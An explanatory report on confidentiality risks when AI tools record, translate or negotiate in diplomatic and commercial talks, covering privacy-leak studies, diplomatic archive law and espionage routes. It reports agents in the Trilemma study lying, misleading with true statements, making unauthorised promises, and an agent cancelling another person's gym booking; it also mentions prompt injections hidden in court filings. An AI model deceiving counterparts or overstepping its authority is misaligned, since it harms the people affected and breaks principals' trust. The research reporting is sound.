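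These judgements are harder in groups. If an agent holds five private facts and twelve people read its message, there are sixty combinations of fact and reader, and revealing one fact to one person who shouldn't know it is a leak. The message can therefore include only those private facts that all twelve readers are allowed to know.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants reveal sensitive personal facts, using 562 invented workplace conversations. In each, an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. Its notes on that person include sensitive facts, such as an illness or an immigration problem, and harmless preferences that follow from them, such as avoiding late shifts. When a colleague asks a legitimate question, for example about scheduling, a good answer uses the preference without revealing the reason. Another AI model judged whether each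 answer revealed the sensitive fact, directly or by strong implication.

With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49% of the conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. Five small open-weight models leaked in 58% to 69%. The researchers also compared group chats with private ones, this time telling the model who should not learn the secret. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the private chats and 27% of the group chats, and Gemini in 10% and 23%. Six of the seven models leaked more in group chats, and one small model leaked slightly less.

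A strict privacy instruction cut leaks to about 9% for both large models, but the share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the person's preferences fell from 82% to 66%. Making the model work through the privacy question step by step gave a better tradeoff for Gemini, whose leaks fell to 18% with almost no loss of usefulness. The small models still leaked in 22% to 40% of conversations under that method.

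This complicates the case for local software. A small model on the ministry's own laptop sends nothing to a provider, but it may be more likely to reveal confidential information to the other delegation. The small Llama models often failed because they lost track of who was in the conversation. The larger models more often leaked information because they misjudged what was appropriate for the whole group, or leaked it even though they had answered separate questions about privacy correctly.

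The percentages probably don't apply to today's agents. Newer models have replaced the two large ones, the conversations were synthetic and in English, and any disclosure counted as a leak even if the person might not have minded. The gap between private and group chats is more useful because it suggests that testing an agent one-to-one can make it look safer than it is.

### Agents that speak for an absent person

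In MuPPET, a good answer was always possible, but *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied what agents do when keeping a secret, being honest and doing the job conflict. In a simulated company, four employees have their AI agents divide two tasks among the employees through Slack, a workplace chat service. Each task needs one data scientist, and Bob is fixed to the first task. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, both refuse to work with him because of past harassment. Each has told only trusted colleagues about this, in private messages that her agent can read.

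The agents had instructions not to reveal or hint at anything private, but the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for "the actual obstacle". Alice's agent could give a false or misleading reason for wanting the second task, reveal the real reason, decline to explain, or give in and take the first task. Alice was poorly prepared for the second task, so the researchers could check claims about her suitability against her messages.

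The experiment ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which put 140 agents in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of them made a false claim, and another 66 misled the others using only true statements, typically by presenting a minor consideration as the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. Two closed models made false claims less often. Claude Opus 5 did so in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20, but Claude Opus 5 misled with true statements in 11 more.

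Instructions about secrecy made agents less likely to reveal confidential information but more likely to mislead someone. The share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% with no instruction to 29% with a general one and 1% with a strict, specific one. The share that misled nobody fell from 38% with no instruction to 20% with the general one and 21% with the strict one. Adding an order never to lie did not reduce false claims, which 30 of 100 agents made with the order and 28 made without it.

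The agents usually revealed the secret under procedural pressure, such as a deadline or a yes-or-no question. They often checked that a message didn't name Bob, then wrote in a channel he could read that "the pairing" was the problem. They also protected some secrets much better than others. Under the strict instruction, 16% still revealed that their employee was unprepared for the second task, although that came from the same private exchange as the complaint about Bob. They seem to have treated it as ordinary work information. A company's limit price also looks like work information, so an agent told to "respect confidentiality" may not protect it unless someone specifically tells it to.

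Agents also made promises that nobody had authorised. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour, such as help with a review. In a negotiation, the other side might try to hold the company to such a promise. Taraz and colleagues also mention a real case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's reservation.

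All the results come from one scenario, designed to leave the agents no fully satisfactory choice, and some models showed signs of suspecting a test. The researchers therefore don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. But a negotiation creates a similar conflict, because each side has a limit it wants to hide and the other side has good reason to ask about it.

### A direct question about the limit price

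Suppose the only issue left in the gas talks is the price the ministry will pay the company, and the delegations leave their agents to settle it overnight. The company is asking $8 a unit but would accept $6. The ministry's agent asks the company's agent, "Would you take less than seven?"

If the company's agent answers truthfully, the price will probably end up near $6, even if the ministry was ready to pay $7.50. On 100 million units, that would cost the company up to $150 million. If the company's own lawyer asks the same question in a private channel, the agent should answer it.

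**Refusing** is honest, and it reveals nothing if the agent refuses every question about its limit. Suppose the ministry asks whether the limit is below $7 and thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. An agent that tries to be helpful might say "no" when that is true and refuse only when the true answer is "yes", so the ministry could infer from a refusal that the limit is below $7. Even if the agent gives the true "no" only half the time, a refusal raises the probability of a limit below $7 from one-half to two-thirds. The main drawback of consistent refusal is delay, as in *Trilemma*, where many runs ended in deadlock because neither agent would explain itself or give way.

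**Deflecting** keeps the talks moving. The agent could offer $7.60 if the ministry commits to ten years. Any offer reveals something about the company's position, but the company can decide in advance how much. Deflection becomes deceptive if the agent says that pipeline costs rule out a lower price when they don't, and the ministry's engineers may be able to check that claim. Even a fairly honest model may give a false excuse when one is convenient. In another *Trilemma* test, an agent could avoid Bob by accepting a movable appointment and then presenting it as fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 10 runs, although it had misled nobody in 11 of 20 cases in the main test.

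**Lying** that $7 is the company's floor hides the limit best at first. Human negotiators often bluff like this. The American Bar Association's model rules don't ordinarily treat a lawyer's statement about what a client would settle for as a statement of material fact, though the size of the gas reserves would be a material fact. But if the ministry can pay no more than $6.80, the bluff may end talks that could have produced a deal. If the company later accepts $6.50, the ministry has reason to doubt whatever else the company's agent has said. The agent's log may also contain both the true limit and the false answer, a record that a human negotiator's bluff rarely leaves, and an opponent might obtain it in a later lawsuit.

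The company's agent should probably refuse all questions about the limit and keep making offers. A safer approach is not to give it the limit. The company could authorise offers down to $7.25 and require a person's approval for anything lower. If the ministry's agent asks about $7, the company's agent can truthfully say that it has no authority to agree. This reveals something about its instructions, but not the lowest price the company would accept. The company would also need someone available during the night to approve lower offers.

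Withholding the limit from the agent also helps against manipulation. An opponent can hide instructions for AI readers in a document. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) describes a litigant who did this in court papers. An agent that reads the ministry's draft contract might follow such instructions even if it has been told to be careful. The company can give outside documents to a separate agent that has no access to its pricing files and no way to send messages.

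## Diplomatic talks: what international law protects and what ministries allow

The ministry in the gas talks has a protection that the company lacks. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars a host country from searching a foreign embassy's papers and generally bars its courts from using them as evidence. Almost every state has joined the convention and compliance is high, as Denza notes in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. But its drafters had paper files and couriers in mind, and it is uncertain how far it protects a transcript on an AI company's server.

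### What the convention protects

Article 24 makes the archives and documents of a diplomatic mission "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be." According to Denza's *Inviolability of the Archives*, "inviolable" means that the host state's officials must leave the archives alone and that the host state must protect them from other people.

Article 27 gives the same status to official correspondence, including messages in transit to or from the embassy. An embassy may write in code but needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. Article 30 covers a diplomat's own papers and correspondence, so the host's police could not lawfully read meeting notes on an ambassador's personal laptop, even if the notes never entered the embassy's files.

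Under Article 37, administrative and technical staff have most of a diplomat's immunities, unless they are nationals or permanent residents of the host country. An interpreter or computer technician on the embassy's staff can therefore refuse to testify in the host country's courts. An engineer at an AI provider has no such immunity, even if the provider's software does the interpreter's job. These immunities don't apply against a diplomat's own government, so they would not have protected the Helsinki interpreter from a congressional subpoena.

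The convention protects permanent missions, and the 1969 Convention on Special Missions gives similar protection to a delegation visiting for a week of talks, but neither treaty protects the company's notes. Far fewer states have joined the 1969 treaty, and in states that haven't joined it, the delegation has to rely on customary law or an agreement with the host.

### A leaked cable and the test of control

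In 2010 Britain created a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. It had removed the islands' inhabitants in the early 1970s. Later in 2010 The Guardian published a cable, obtained through WikiLeaks, in which the US embassy in London appeared to report on a meeting with British officials in May 2009. According to the cable, a British official named Colin Roberts said a reserve would in effect end the islanders' claims to resettle, and that there would be no "Man Fridays" on the uninhabited islands. Olivier Bancoult, who chairs the Chagos Refugees Group, wanted to use the cable to prove that the reserve's real purpose was to keep the islanders out.

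In *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the UK Supreme Court agreed unanimously that Bancoult could use the cable. He still lost, because most of the judges thought it could not have changed the outcome.

Lord Sumption held that a document belongs to a mission's archive if the mission's staff control it, regardless of who wrote it, what it contains or where it is. Electronic files count if the staff control access to them. He rejected the view that inviolability only stops officials from seizing papers. A court is part of the host state, so it would itself violate Article 24 if it accepted a confidential embassy document passed on without authority.

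An embassy can lose this protection if it gives a document to an outsider or if the document becomes freely available to the public. The cable had gone to Washington, to US military commands and to the embassy in Mauritius. Nobody could show that the leaked copy came from London, and a copy in the State Department's files belongs to the department, not the embassy. By the time of the case, anyone could read the cable in a newspaper.

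An AI note-taker that sends its summary to everyone on a calendar invitation could cause the same difficulty within minutes. Unless the mission keeps control of them, copies in another ministry's files are outside the mission's archive, so Article 24 doesn't protect them, though other laws may.

### Is a provider a warehouse or a recipient?

If an official at the ministry's embassy transcribes the gas talks with a commercial tool that stores the text in a third country, the distance alone shouldn't affect the transcript's protection. Lord Mance quoted Rosalyn Higgins, who later became president of the International Court of Justice, for the view that Article 24 covers archives an embassy stores in another building. A provider that holds encrypted files for which only the embassy has the key does much the same job as a warehouse.

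A provider that may read the transcript, train on it or pass it on is more like an outsider to whom the embassy has given a copy. Contracts that limit what the provider may do fall in between. Lord Sumption accepted that a mission might keep control through the terms on which it sends a document, but he was discussing transfers to another government body and left the details open. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale thought that restrictions on further use, such as a confidentiality marking, are a form of control. A contract that forbids any use or disclosure is a stronger restriction than a marking, so an embassy with such a contract would have a good argument that it kept control of the transcript. That argument would be poor under consumer terms.

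Protection may be lost even if the ministry never authorised its aide to use the translation app on his phone. In an earlier case about the International Tin Council, whose archives had the same protection as an embassy's, the House of Lords held that protection ends if the recipient could reasonably assume that the person handing over a document had authority to do so. A provider with millions of users has little reason to doubt that any one of them has authority to share a document.

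Even if the transcript is part of the archive, the convention mainly binds the host state. Sumption described an archive's status as holding against everyone, but the host has to enforce it. The country where the server is located may be neither the host nor the embassy's own state. Article 40 requires such third countries to protect official communications "in transit". This plausibly covers speech that passes through a data centre for a few seconds, but it fits poorly with a transcript stored there for years. The provider isn't a party to the convention. If a court in the third country orders the provider to produce the transcript, the ministry could claim immunity for state property, but only if somebody tells the ministry about the order in time.

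The convention also can't protect what one side tells the other. If Roberts's office had recorded the same meeting, the recording would have been a British document, and Article 24 would not have kept it out of a British court. In the gas talks, inviolability may protect the ministry's transcript of "We could live with forty per cent", but the company can use its own transcript as it likes, subject to any confidentiality agreement and recording laws.

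### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia keeps key records, such as its laws and land registry, only in digital form, and wanted copies abroad in case of an attack. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 rather than simply claim that copies on a foreign server were diplomatic archives. Laura Kask, a government lawyer quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said Estonia did not want to be the first to find out in court whether the Vienna Convention applied.

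The agreement's full text appears in the bill that Luxembourg's parliament considered, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). In the preamble, the two governments call the Vienna Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. Article 6 therefore treats everything Estonia stores in the data centre as Estonian archives, exempt from search and seizure. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and no court can seize the equipment.

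Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data to Estonia's authorised representative and no one else. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg has to protect the data as it would its own archives. Such a clause makes sense for a country that fears losing its government to an invasion.

Luxembourg's government explained in a note to the bill that the site, though called a data embassy, is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to it. The agreement gives no immunity to any person.

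Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Other hosts may offer less security. Pinsent Masons reports that under a law Saudi Arabia proposed in 2025, the government could end an arrangement on national security grounds or if diplomatic relations broke down, and the law's protections would normally continue for only 120 days. The guest state would have to move its data in that time, during the kind of crisis for which it wanted a copy abroad. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes the idea as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control.

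Estonia's agreement covers data on Estonia's own equipment, in rooms set aside for that equipment, so an agreement like it wouldn't protect a transcript made with an ordinary commercial note-taker. A ministry could run a transcription model on its own equipment in rooms like these and have the host country recognise the output as archives. But the agreement would bind only the two governments that signed it, so it wouldn't protect a copy sent to a provider in a third country.

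### Timor-Leste v. Australia

The invented gas talks resemble a real dispute. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 and was soon negotiating with Australia over the oil and gas in the sea between them, above all the Greater Sunrise field. In 2006 the two countries signed a treaty to share the field's revenue equally and postpone settling their maritime boundary for 50 years.

Timor-Leste later alleged that Australia's foreign intelligence service had bugged Timorese cabinet offices in Dili during the 2004 negotiations. It said officers had hidden microphones in the walls under cover of an Australian aid project to renovate the building, allowing Australia to listen to ministers discussing their position in private. The allegation came from a former intelligence officer known as Witness K, and the Australian government would neither confirm nor deny it. In 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration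 to have the treaty declared invalid, arguing that Australia had not negotiated in good faith.

The Vienna Convention's rules on archives were of little use to Timor-Leste because they protect an embassy from its host state and don't cover a cabinet room in a state's own capital.

In December 2013, shortly before a hearing in Timor-Leste's arbitration against Australia, Australia's domestic security agency, ASIO, raided the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste. Officers took documents and electronic data, including correspondence about the case. Timor-Leste applied to the International Court of Justice two weeks later. Australia replied that it had acted to protect national security. Its attorney-general promised that Australia's lawyers in the arbitration would not see the material, but kept the right to use it for national-security purposes, including possible prosecutions.

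The judges thought this left a real risk to Timor-Leste. In their order of 3 March 2014 in the International Court of Justice case *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data*, they told Australia to keep the material sealed and to make sure nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. Both measures passed by twelve votes to four. They also ordered Australia, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers about the arbitration, future boundary negotiations or related proceedings.

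The judges found it plausible that a state has a right to conduct an arbitration or a negotiation without interference from the other side, including a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers, and that this right might follow from the equality of sovereign states. They did not rely on the protection of diplomatic archives in Article 24. The right they described could protect much more than that article does, because the papers were in an ordinary law office in the opponent's own capital.

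However, an order of this kind requires only that the right be "plausible". LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia*, an article in an Australian lawyers' journal, says the court appears to have accepted the right, but that it is less clear whether international law allows an exception for national security. The judges never decided the point. The two governments postponed a hearing due in September 2014 so that they could seek a settlement, and in March 2015 Australia offered to return the papers. SBS's *ICJ confirms Aust to return Timor docs* reported that the court authorised this in April. Timor-Leste then withdrew the case.

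Timor-Leste also withdrew its arbitration, and in 2018 the two countries signed a boundary treaty that gives Timor-Leste at least 70% of Greater Sunrise's revenue. No international tribunal has decided whether the bugging happened or whether it would have made the 2006 treaty invalid. Australia prosecuted Witness K and Collaery for disclosing secrets. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, and a new attorney-general dropped the case against Collaery in 2022.

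The order is probably the best authority for a ministry whose lawyers keep AI transcripts with a provider in the other side's country. If a government may not take another state's legal advice from a lawyer's office, it probably may not take the same advice from the lawyer's software company. But Timor-Leste could go to court within two weeks because officers had visibly entered an office and removed material, whereas a provider might hand over a transcript without the ministry learning of it. Both countries had also accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, which many states have not.

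### What institutions allow

In April 2025 the European Commission began excluding AI agents from its online meetings. heise's *EU Commission bans AI agents in online meetings* reports that the rule seems to have first applied at a meeting with a network that helps businesses and public bodies go digital, where a slide on etiquette included the line "No AI agents are allowed". The Commission confirmed the rule to Politico but gave no reasons. heise suggests two possible reasons, that summaries may include things nobody said and that the meeting's content may end up with AI companies or in their training data.

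The slide doesn't define "agent". Its rule clearly covers a bot that joins a call to take notes, and Jackson (2025), in *'No AI Agents are Allowed.' EU Bans Use of AI Assistants*, interpreted it as applying to assistants that transcribe or record. It is less clear whether the rule covers a transcriber on an aide's laptop, although the likely reasons for it apply equally to the bot and the transcriber.

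Administrators can now set Microsoft Teams to block identified outside bots automatically, as Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft just gave Teams meetings a new layer of protection*. But to keep out an unseen transcriber on a laptop, a host has to rely on people obeying the rule. Diplomats have some reason to obey it, since a delegation caught recording may find that its counterparts stop saying anything useful.

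Older secrecy rules also apply to AI tools. The rules of procedure of the EU Council, where ministers from the member states meet, place its closed deliberations under professional secrecy. A delegate who used a consumer AI note-taker in them could breach that duty. The UN Security Council can decide to keep only one copy of a private meeting's record, held by the Secretary-General. Its members do much of their bargaining in informal consultations, which have no official record. Even with secure software, an AI transcript of either kind of meeting would defeat the purpose of these arrangements.

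Institutions are more willing to use AI they control. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, built its own speech-recognition software to transcribe its meetings. In 2024 the US State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, for unclassified work such as summarising and translating documents. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was about to open its own platform in July 2026, with models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Some of those models have open weights, so the Parliament could run them on its own machines. It probably has to rely on a contract for the others.

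These policies are consistent with the Commission's ban. An institution can reasonably use AI for its own documents while refusing to let a guest's software send what is said in a meeting to a company the institution has never dealt with. Guests may object to the institution's software for the same reason.

### The case for AI in the room

Small delegations have the most to gain from translation apps. A UN meeting in all six official languages normally takes 14 interpreters. The UN provides them for formal meetings, but smaller informal meetings, where delegates often settle the wording of a text, may be held only in English. A delegate with weak English can lose track of these discussions, and an app could help her at almost no cost.

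Small missions also have fewer people. A large country can send a note-taker to each of five simultaneous meetings, while a mission of three diplomats has to choose which to attend. With transcripts, the small mission could read what it missed and check whether a rival has quietly changed position. A ban on AI tools applies to every delegation, but it does the most harm to those that can't afford to hire people to do the same work.

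The same delegations may be the least able to use the tools safely. A small foreign ministry is less likely to have its own servers or a negotiated contract, so its diplomats may use consumer apps, which may also translate their language less well. This is a good reason for conference organisers to supply the tools to everyone, so that a delegation's access to the discussion doesn't depend on its budget.

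### The case for leaving no record

A negotiator may suggest a compromise that her capital hasn't approved, to find out whether approval is worth seeking. If the other side rejects it, she can say she was only thinking aloud. Diplomats do the same in writing with "non-papers", unsigned documents that commit nobody. If there is a verbatim transcript, a rival can quote her compromise as a starting point, and opponents at home can call it a betrayal. Knowing this, she might wait for instructions before suggesting anything new, and the talks would take longer or never reach the compromise.

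In the Chagos case, only an American diplomat's summary attributed the phrase "Man Fridays" to Roberts, who denied under oath that he had used it. A recording would have settled the matter. The case also shows why some people want fuller records, because the islanders had a strong interest in knowing what officials had said about their right to go home but lacked the evidence to prove it. The deniability that can help negotiators try out useful ideas can also protect an official who says something he shouldn't.

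Negotiators are probably inhibited less by how complete a record is than by who will be able to read it and how soon. Governments have long kept detailed accounts of their leaders' conversations, including Reagan and Gorbachev's in Geneva. Both men knew that people were taking notes, but they could expect each government to keep its notes to itself for a long time. If so, a transcript that only the two foreign ministries hold does much less harm than one that is also stored on a provider's server.

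Translation is therefore easier to justify than recording. It can let a delegate take part who otherwise couldn't, and it doesn't have to leave a record. Delegations could allow software that translates without saving text, write an agreed summary at the end of each day, and leave all devices outside when they want to explore ideas. They would still have to trust the hardware supplier.

In the gas talks, the ministry might propose that its embassy make the only transcript, on its own machine, where Article 24 would protect it. The company would probably refuse, because it would then depend on the ministry for the only full record of what each side had offered.

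## Espionage: how a record of a negotiation can reach another state

States spy on negotiations, including commercial ones, and on the lawyers involved. In 2014, the New York Times reported on a classified document, leaked by Edward Snowden, that describes Australia's signals intelligence agency monitoring Indonesian officials' talks with an American law firm about trade disputes with the United States. The agency offered what it learned to its US counterpart. Getting such material has often taken a lot of work. According to Timor-Leste, Australia had to plant microphones in the walls of Timorese cabinet offices.

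An AI tool can save a spy much of that work just by making a searchable copy and storing it somewhere the parties don't control. In the gas talks, neither delegation runs the servers that hold the aide's transcript, and the ministry doesn't know it exists. Another state could get the transcript by ordering the provider to hand it over, hacking the provider, recruiting an insider, breaking into a participant's device or supplying the tool itself.

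The public evidence below comes from incidents involving email, messaging apps and cipher machines. It shows that these routes work, but not how often anyone has used them against AI tools. None of the incidents is a confirmed case of a state obtaining a record of a negotiation from an AI note-taker or translator. Such a case may have occurred without becoming public, since a government that learns an opponent's bargaining position has good reason to keep quiet.

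### What encryption hides, and from whom

Nearly every provider advertises encryption, but the word can mean several things. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from listening to the audio on its way to the provider. Encryption at rest protects stored files if someone steals a disk, but the provider usually holds the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants have keys, so the provider can't read what it carries.

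An online note-taker can't easily use end-to-end encryption, because its model needs readable words to write a summary. If one participant adds a note-taker to an encrypted call, the note-taker's provider gets a readable copy. Some companies run their models in protected hardware that is meant to stop even the operator from reading the data. This helps, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this protection, often with physical access to the machine. Running the model on the delegation's own computer protects better against the provider, which then receives nothing.

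### American orders to the provider

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. US authorities can therefore demand a transcript held in a Frankfurt data centre if an American company runs the service. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said this had never happened.

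However, the CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations. Prosecutors normally need a warrant to read a transcript, and a judge must find probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. Prosecutors could probably get the company's transcripts if they had good evidence that it had bribed a minister over the gas field, but they couldn't lawfully use the act just to learn its lowest price. The act also doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data, so a file stays unreadable if only the customer has the key.

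Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it in time, but agencies can still use it for now. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives to companies stay in force until they expire, and that a special court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying. Collection may continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*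 (2026).

A note-taking company may well fall under the section, because in 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. An agency could then target the deputy minister in Berlin. It couldn't target the negotiator in Houston, but it would collect his side of any conversation with her. A directive can also cover future communications, so deleting old transcripts is only a partial defence. FISA orders are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a note-taking company has ever received one.

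Baratta (2026) writes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November, supporters of the section were trying to renew it through the annual defence bill before a new Congress could reform it. Sledge reports that opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms and have long sought a warrant requirement. The warrant proposal that the Congressional Research Service describes covers searches for Americans' communications, so it wouldn't protect the ministry.

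Even a permanent lapse would give the ministry little protection. Agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A government's negotiators easily meet that definition, though a private foreign company often doesn't. US agencies can also collect communications outside the United States under presidential authority. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

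A 2022 US executive order forbids intelligence agencies to collect foreign companies' secrets just to give American companies a competitive advantage. It allows them to collect intelligence on foreign governments' intentions for national-security purposes, and a government could plausibly treat a large gas deal as a national-security matter.

### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Western governments often read this as a duty to hand over whatever an intelligence agency wants. Huawei, which makes telephone-network equipment, has argued that Chinese law doesn't let the state force it to build back doors into its products. The phrase "in accordance with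 the law" gives some support to a narrower reading, as does Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's rights.

The narrower reading of the text may be correct, but a foreign customer can't rely on it. A Chinese company has little chance of defeating an intelligence agency in court, and article 7 would probably stop it from telling the customer about a demand. American companies may also have to keep quiet, but they can challenge a directive before the FISA court, as one did unsuccessfully in 2008.

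Using a Chinese provider and using a Chinese model carry different risks, though people sometimes confuse them. If the ministry's aide pastes a transcript into DeepSeek's app, a Chinese company receives the text. If the ministry downloads one of DeepSeek's open-weight models and runs it on a computer with no network connection, DeepSeek receives nothing it could hand over. Running the model this way may protect secrecy better than using an online service from a friendly country.

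### Breaking into the provider

A hacker who gets into a provider's systems may be able to search the records of thousands of customers at once. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China got into Microsoft's cloud email and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. They also got into the accounts of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing in the weeks before the secretary of state visited China. Encrypting the stored email did not protect it, because the hackers could pass as people with permission to read it. The breach is perhaps the closest public precedent for a state stealing a ministry's AI transcripts from a commercial provider.

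The 2025 breach of TeleMessage shows how keeping an extra copy can expose messages sent through a secure app. TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps that archived each message, so that government agencies and banks could meet record-keeping rules. A news photograph showed President Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, using one of these apps at a cabinet meeting. Within days, a hacker broke in and took archived messages. Reuters later identified more than 60 government users in the stolen data, including diplomatic staff and at least one White House employee. It found nothing clearly sensitive and no messages from Waltz.

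The modified app sent copies of messages to TeleMessage, which could read them, and the hacker took them from TeleMessage without breaking Signal's encryption. TeleMessage was an intermediary, not an AI tool, and there is no public evidence that the hacker worked for a state. But an online note-taker on an encrypted call creates the same weakness, and its provider usually keeps a better-organized record.

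In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents used flaws in software Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and HR. Cathedral said they reached internal meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said that nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude. It shut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

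This was a test under Anthropic's vulnerability-disclosure programme, not espionage, and the two companies dispute how serious it was. The test gives little indication of whether an outsider could reach what customers type into Claude. Anthropic was in a position more like the gas company's, because software it had bought from others had exposed records of its own meetings. In the gas talks, the aide's transcript depends on four companies, each with its own suppliers.

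Processing conversations locally avoids creating a central store of records, and deleting records quickly keeps such a store smaller. Encryption can protect finished transcripts if only the customer holds the key, but it doesn't protect words that the provider's model is processing while a hacker has access to the provider's systems.

### Insiders

An insider can see whatever their job gives them access to, which at a badly run provider may be every customer's transcripts. Encryption doesn't prevent this if employees can use the key. Providers can limit how many people have access and log each time someone opens a file, and customers can hold the key themselves or process everything locally.

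US prosecutors said Saudi Arabia recruited employees at Twitter, one of whom looked up private data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left the country before he could be tried, but in 2022 a jury convicted a second employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. A foreign government that recruited an employee at a note-taking company could obtain records of confidential conversations, which would reveal much more than phone numbers.

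Delegations have insiders too. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a room used for highly confidential meetings. He had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the complaint as described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). The charge is unproven, and neither report names a state behind the recorder. If the allegation is true, he took a considerable risk to get audio from one room, whereas an insider may only need to open a shared folder if an AI note-taker saves transcripts there.

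### A compromised device

Spyware on a participant's phone or laptop can capture whatever that person can see or hear. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the device has to decrypt the words for its user. Local processing does not prevent it either, and can expose more if the device then holds a year of transcripts that would otherwise be stored elsewhere. Deleting transcripts regularly limits the loss, as does leaving phones outside the room.

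In 2022 the Spanish government announced that Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his defence minister the year before. It did not say who was responsible. Someone who infects a phone with Pegasus can listen through its microphone even if nobody uses an AI tool, so a note-taker adds less to this risk than to the others. The main added risk is that the attacker can also get records of meetings held before the infection.

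Criminals have also targeted AI records directly. Security Boulevard reported in December 2025 that two malicious Chrome extensions with 900,000 users were stealing conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The report does not link the extensions to any state.

### A tool from a hostile supplier

Those extensions are also an example of the last route, because their users installed them willingly. A supplier that works for another state gets everything the customer puts into its product. Encryption does not protect the customer if the supplier has the keys or designed the encryption to fail. Local processing helps only if the customer can make sure that the software never connects to a network, even for updates. This is hard for an ordinary buyer to check, which is one reason governments approve particular systems before officials may use them for secrets.

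For decades, more than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. According to a 2020 investigation by the Washington Post and European broadcasters, Egypt used the company's machines, and US intelligence monitored President Anwar Sadat's communications with Cairo while he negotiated peace with Israel at Camp David in 1978.

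An AI translator would be an attractive product for an intelligence agency to sell through a front company, as the CIA and West German intelligence sold rigged cipher machines through Crypto AG. Delegations would carry it into the room themselves and speak clearly into it. It could also change what people hear, which the cipher machines couldn't. If it softened a threat or turned "forty" into "fourteen", the delegations might blame ordinary machine error.

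### Why bulk recordings are now worth more

Intelligence agencies have often collected more recordings than they could listen to. In 2004 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had well over 100,000 hours of foreign-language audio that its linguists had not reviewed.

Suppose an agency steals 10,000 hours of recorded meetings. One analyst working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to hear them all. OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute when it first sold access to its Whisper speech model in 2023, and at that price transcribing the whole collection would cost $3,600. A cheap language model could then search the transcripts, about 90 million words, for price limits, probably at a cost of a few hundred dollars. If the recordings came from an AI note-taker, the provider has already transcribed them.

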